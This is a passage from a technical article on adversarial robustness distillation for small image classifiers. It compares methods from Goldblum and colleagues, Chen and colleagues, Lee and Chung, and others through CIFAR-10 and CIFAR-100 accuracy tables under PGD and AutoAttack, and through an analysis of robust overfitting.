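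1. Run ten steps of PGD against the current student to find $\delta$ for each image.
2. Give the student the altered images.
3. Look up the teacher's probabilities for the clean images.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperature. Goldblum and colleagues mostly set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the second term, so the correct label is used only to generate the attack. The teacher receives only the unaltered images, so its outputs can be computed once and stored. Training the student therefore took about as long as ordinary adversarial training, 41 hours on their hardware.

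Their experiments let readers separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the adversarial images. Every student in the table is a MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, and every teacher is a ResNet-18, which has about five times as many weights. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Teacher | Student trained on clean images | Student trained on adversarial images |
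|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 44.61% |
| Adversarially trained | 38.21% | 50.22% |
| None (correct labels only) | – | 46.90% |

A student trained on clean images with an ordinary teacher, the set-up closest to defensive distillation, had no robustness. Either a robust teacher or adversarial training images gave the student substantial robustness, and using both worked best. When the student trained on adversarial images, an ordinary teacher gave slightly worse results than no teacher, so the gain over adversarial training came from the teacher's robustness and not from soft labels in general.

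The temperature hardly affected the student's robust accuracy. With a robust teacher and clean images, this accuracy was 35.44% at $T = 1$ and between 38% and 39% at temperatures from 10 to 100. Defensive distillation's apparent protection had depended almost entirely on a high temperature, so the two methods clearly work in different ways.

### Results against direct adversarial training

Surprisingly, a student can learn robustness from a robust teacher using only clean images. A likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities reflect features that survive small changes, and a student that closely reproduces those probabilities has to use similar features. Randomly cropping and flipping the images, which trains the student to match the teacher at more points, raised the student's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%.

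However, this robustness does not transfer reliably. Giving the ordinary loss on correct labels a weight of 5% reduced the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 9.65%. Students also inherited less robustness from larger teachers. Goldblum and colleagues used a WideResNet teacher with about 46 million weights, trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on a clean image and on its altered version. The teacher had a robust accuracy of 56.61%, but its student trained on clean images had only 21.69%.

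Training the student on adversarial images largely fixed this. The next table compares the resulting students with MobileNetV2 networks trained without a teacher, again under 20-step PGD.

| Dataset | Training of the small network | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust distillation | 82.63% | 50.42% |
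| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 55.62% | 22.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust distillation | 55.47% | 27.64% |

On CIFAR-100, the student came within one percentage point of its teacher's 28.36% with only 5% as many weights. Distillation also kept its advantage under longer attacks. After 1,000 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, the distilled student had a robust accuracy of 49.98%, compared with 46.51% for the adversarially trained network. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so these tests relied on gradients. Gradient masking is still an unlikely explanation for the gains, because using 50 times as many steps barely reduced accuracy.

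The comparison with adversarial training may be too favourable to distillation, though. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 44.46%, less than the much smaller MobileNetV2's 46.90%. Goldblum and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data, so robust overfitting may well have lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy. Another ResNet-18 distilled from it reached 51.21%. The two networks are the same size, so the gain can't have come from a larger network's knowledge, which suggests that soft labels help to prevent robust overfitting.

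### Self-distillation against robust overfitting

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used distillation to prevent robust overfitting. They made the training targets less extreme through self-distillation, in which the teacher is an earlier network of the same kind as the student. They used two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained only on clean images. They also averaged the network's weights over the later part of training.

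They report gains on five image datasets and with three forms of adversarial training, including FGSM and PGD. They also tested transferred adversarial examples to rule out gradient masking. Their published code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting* (2021), evaluates networks with 20-step PGD.

Chen and colleagues combined several techniques, so it is unclear how much self-distillation contributed. They considered weight averaging and the ordinary teacher essential. Dong and colleagues, who measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, found that the adversarially trained teacher was enough if they tuned the temperature and the balance between soft and correct labels. This result fits their label-noise explanation.

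Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to overconfident targets. They observe that robust networks tend to give probabilities that are smoother and closer to their actual accuracy, and they use self-distillation to produce similar training targets.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Using a more robust teacher, such as a network from the RobustBench leaderboard, often does not improve the student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports tests of older methods with two strong teachers on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD and no teacher had 40.85% accuracy under AutoAttack. With Goldblum and colleagues' method, it had 41.66% with one teacher and 40.79% with the other. With RSLAD, a later method that relies more heavily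 on the teacher's soft labels, it had 44.42% and 40.57%.

These teachers are not typical, because the experimenters chose ones known to transfer robustness poorly. Still, the results show that a teacher's robust accuracy is a poor predictor of its usefulness. In *DARD* (2025), a ResNet-18 student trained by the same method with a much smaller teacher, a ResNet-56, reached 45.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, though differences in training make the two figures hard to compare.

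Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to training images that the student is too small to learn robustly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, ten with each of six methods, and counted the images that all 60 misclassified at their peak robust accuracy. MobileNetV2 had 8,979 such images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, and a large WideResNet had only 1,559. The images are therefore not simply corrupted or mislabelled, since larger networks can learn most of them.

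Their explanation concerns how confident the teacher is about these images. With two classes, let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the correct class and $z$ the student's score for it on the adversarial image. The student's loss is

$$q \log(1+e^{-z}) + (1-q)\log(1+e^{z})$$

It is lowest when the student's probability equals $q$. If the teacher is undecided, with $q = 0.5$, the best score is 0, which a student that recognises nothing in the image already has. If the teacher is 99% sure, the best score is about 4.6. A student that can't represent the feature the teacher relies on can reach this score only by memorising noise in that image. The memorised noise is useless on new images and eventually outweighs what the student had learned correctly.

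Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network built so that it can't detect one of two features. Their experiments on real images support it. A student overfitted less when its teacher, a network of the same kind, came from the peak of training, and more when the teacher came from the end, after it had itself overfitted. They recommend choosing teachers that are uncertain about the images the student can't learn. This also suggests why copying labels with full certainty causes robust overfitting in ordinary adversarial training, where every label has $q = 1$.

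Newer methods adapt the training to the teacher. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) creates two altered versions of each image, an adversarial one for the student and another on which the teacher's guidance remains reliable. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two student architectures, it reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the student methods it compares.

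Distillation can also help produce networks whose robustness can be proved. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) combines a robust teacher with training designed to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, with a small budget of 2/255, the teacher had 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the proof method could guarantee almost none of it. The student had 68.39% under AutoAttack and a guaranteed 65.08%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The method lowered clean accuracy by 9.46 points, and by almost 20 points at the usual budget of 8/255.
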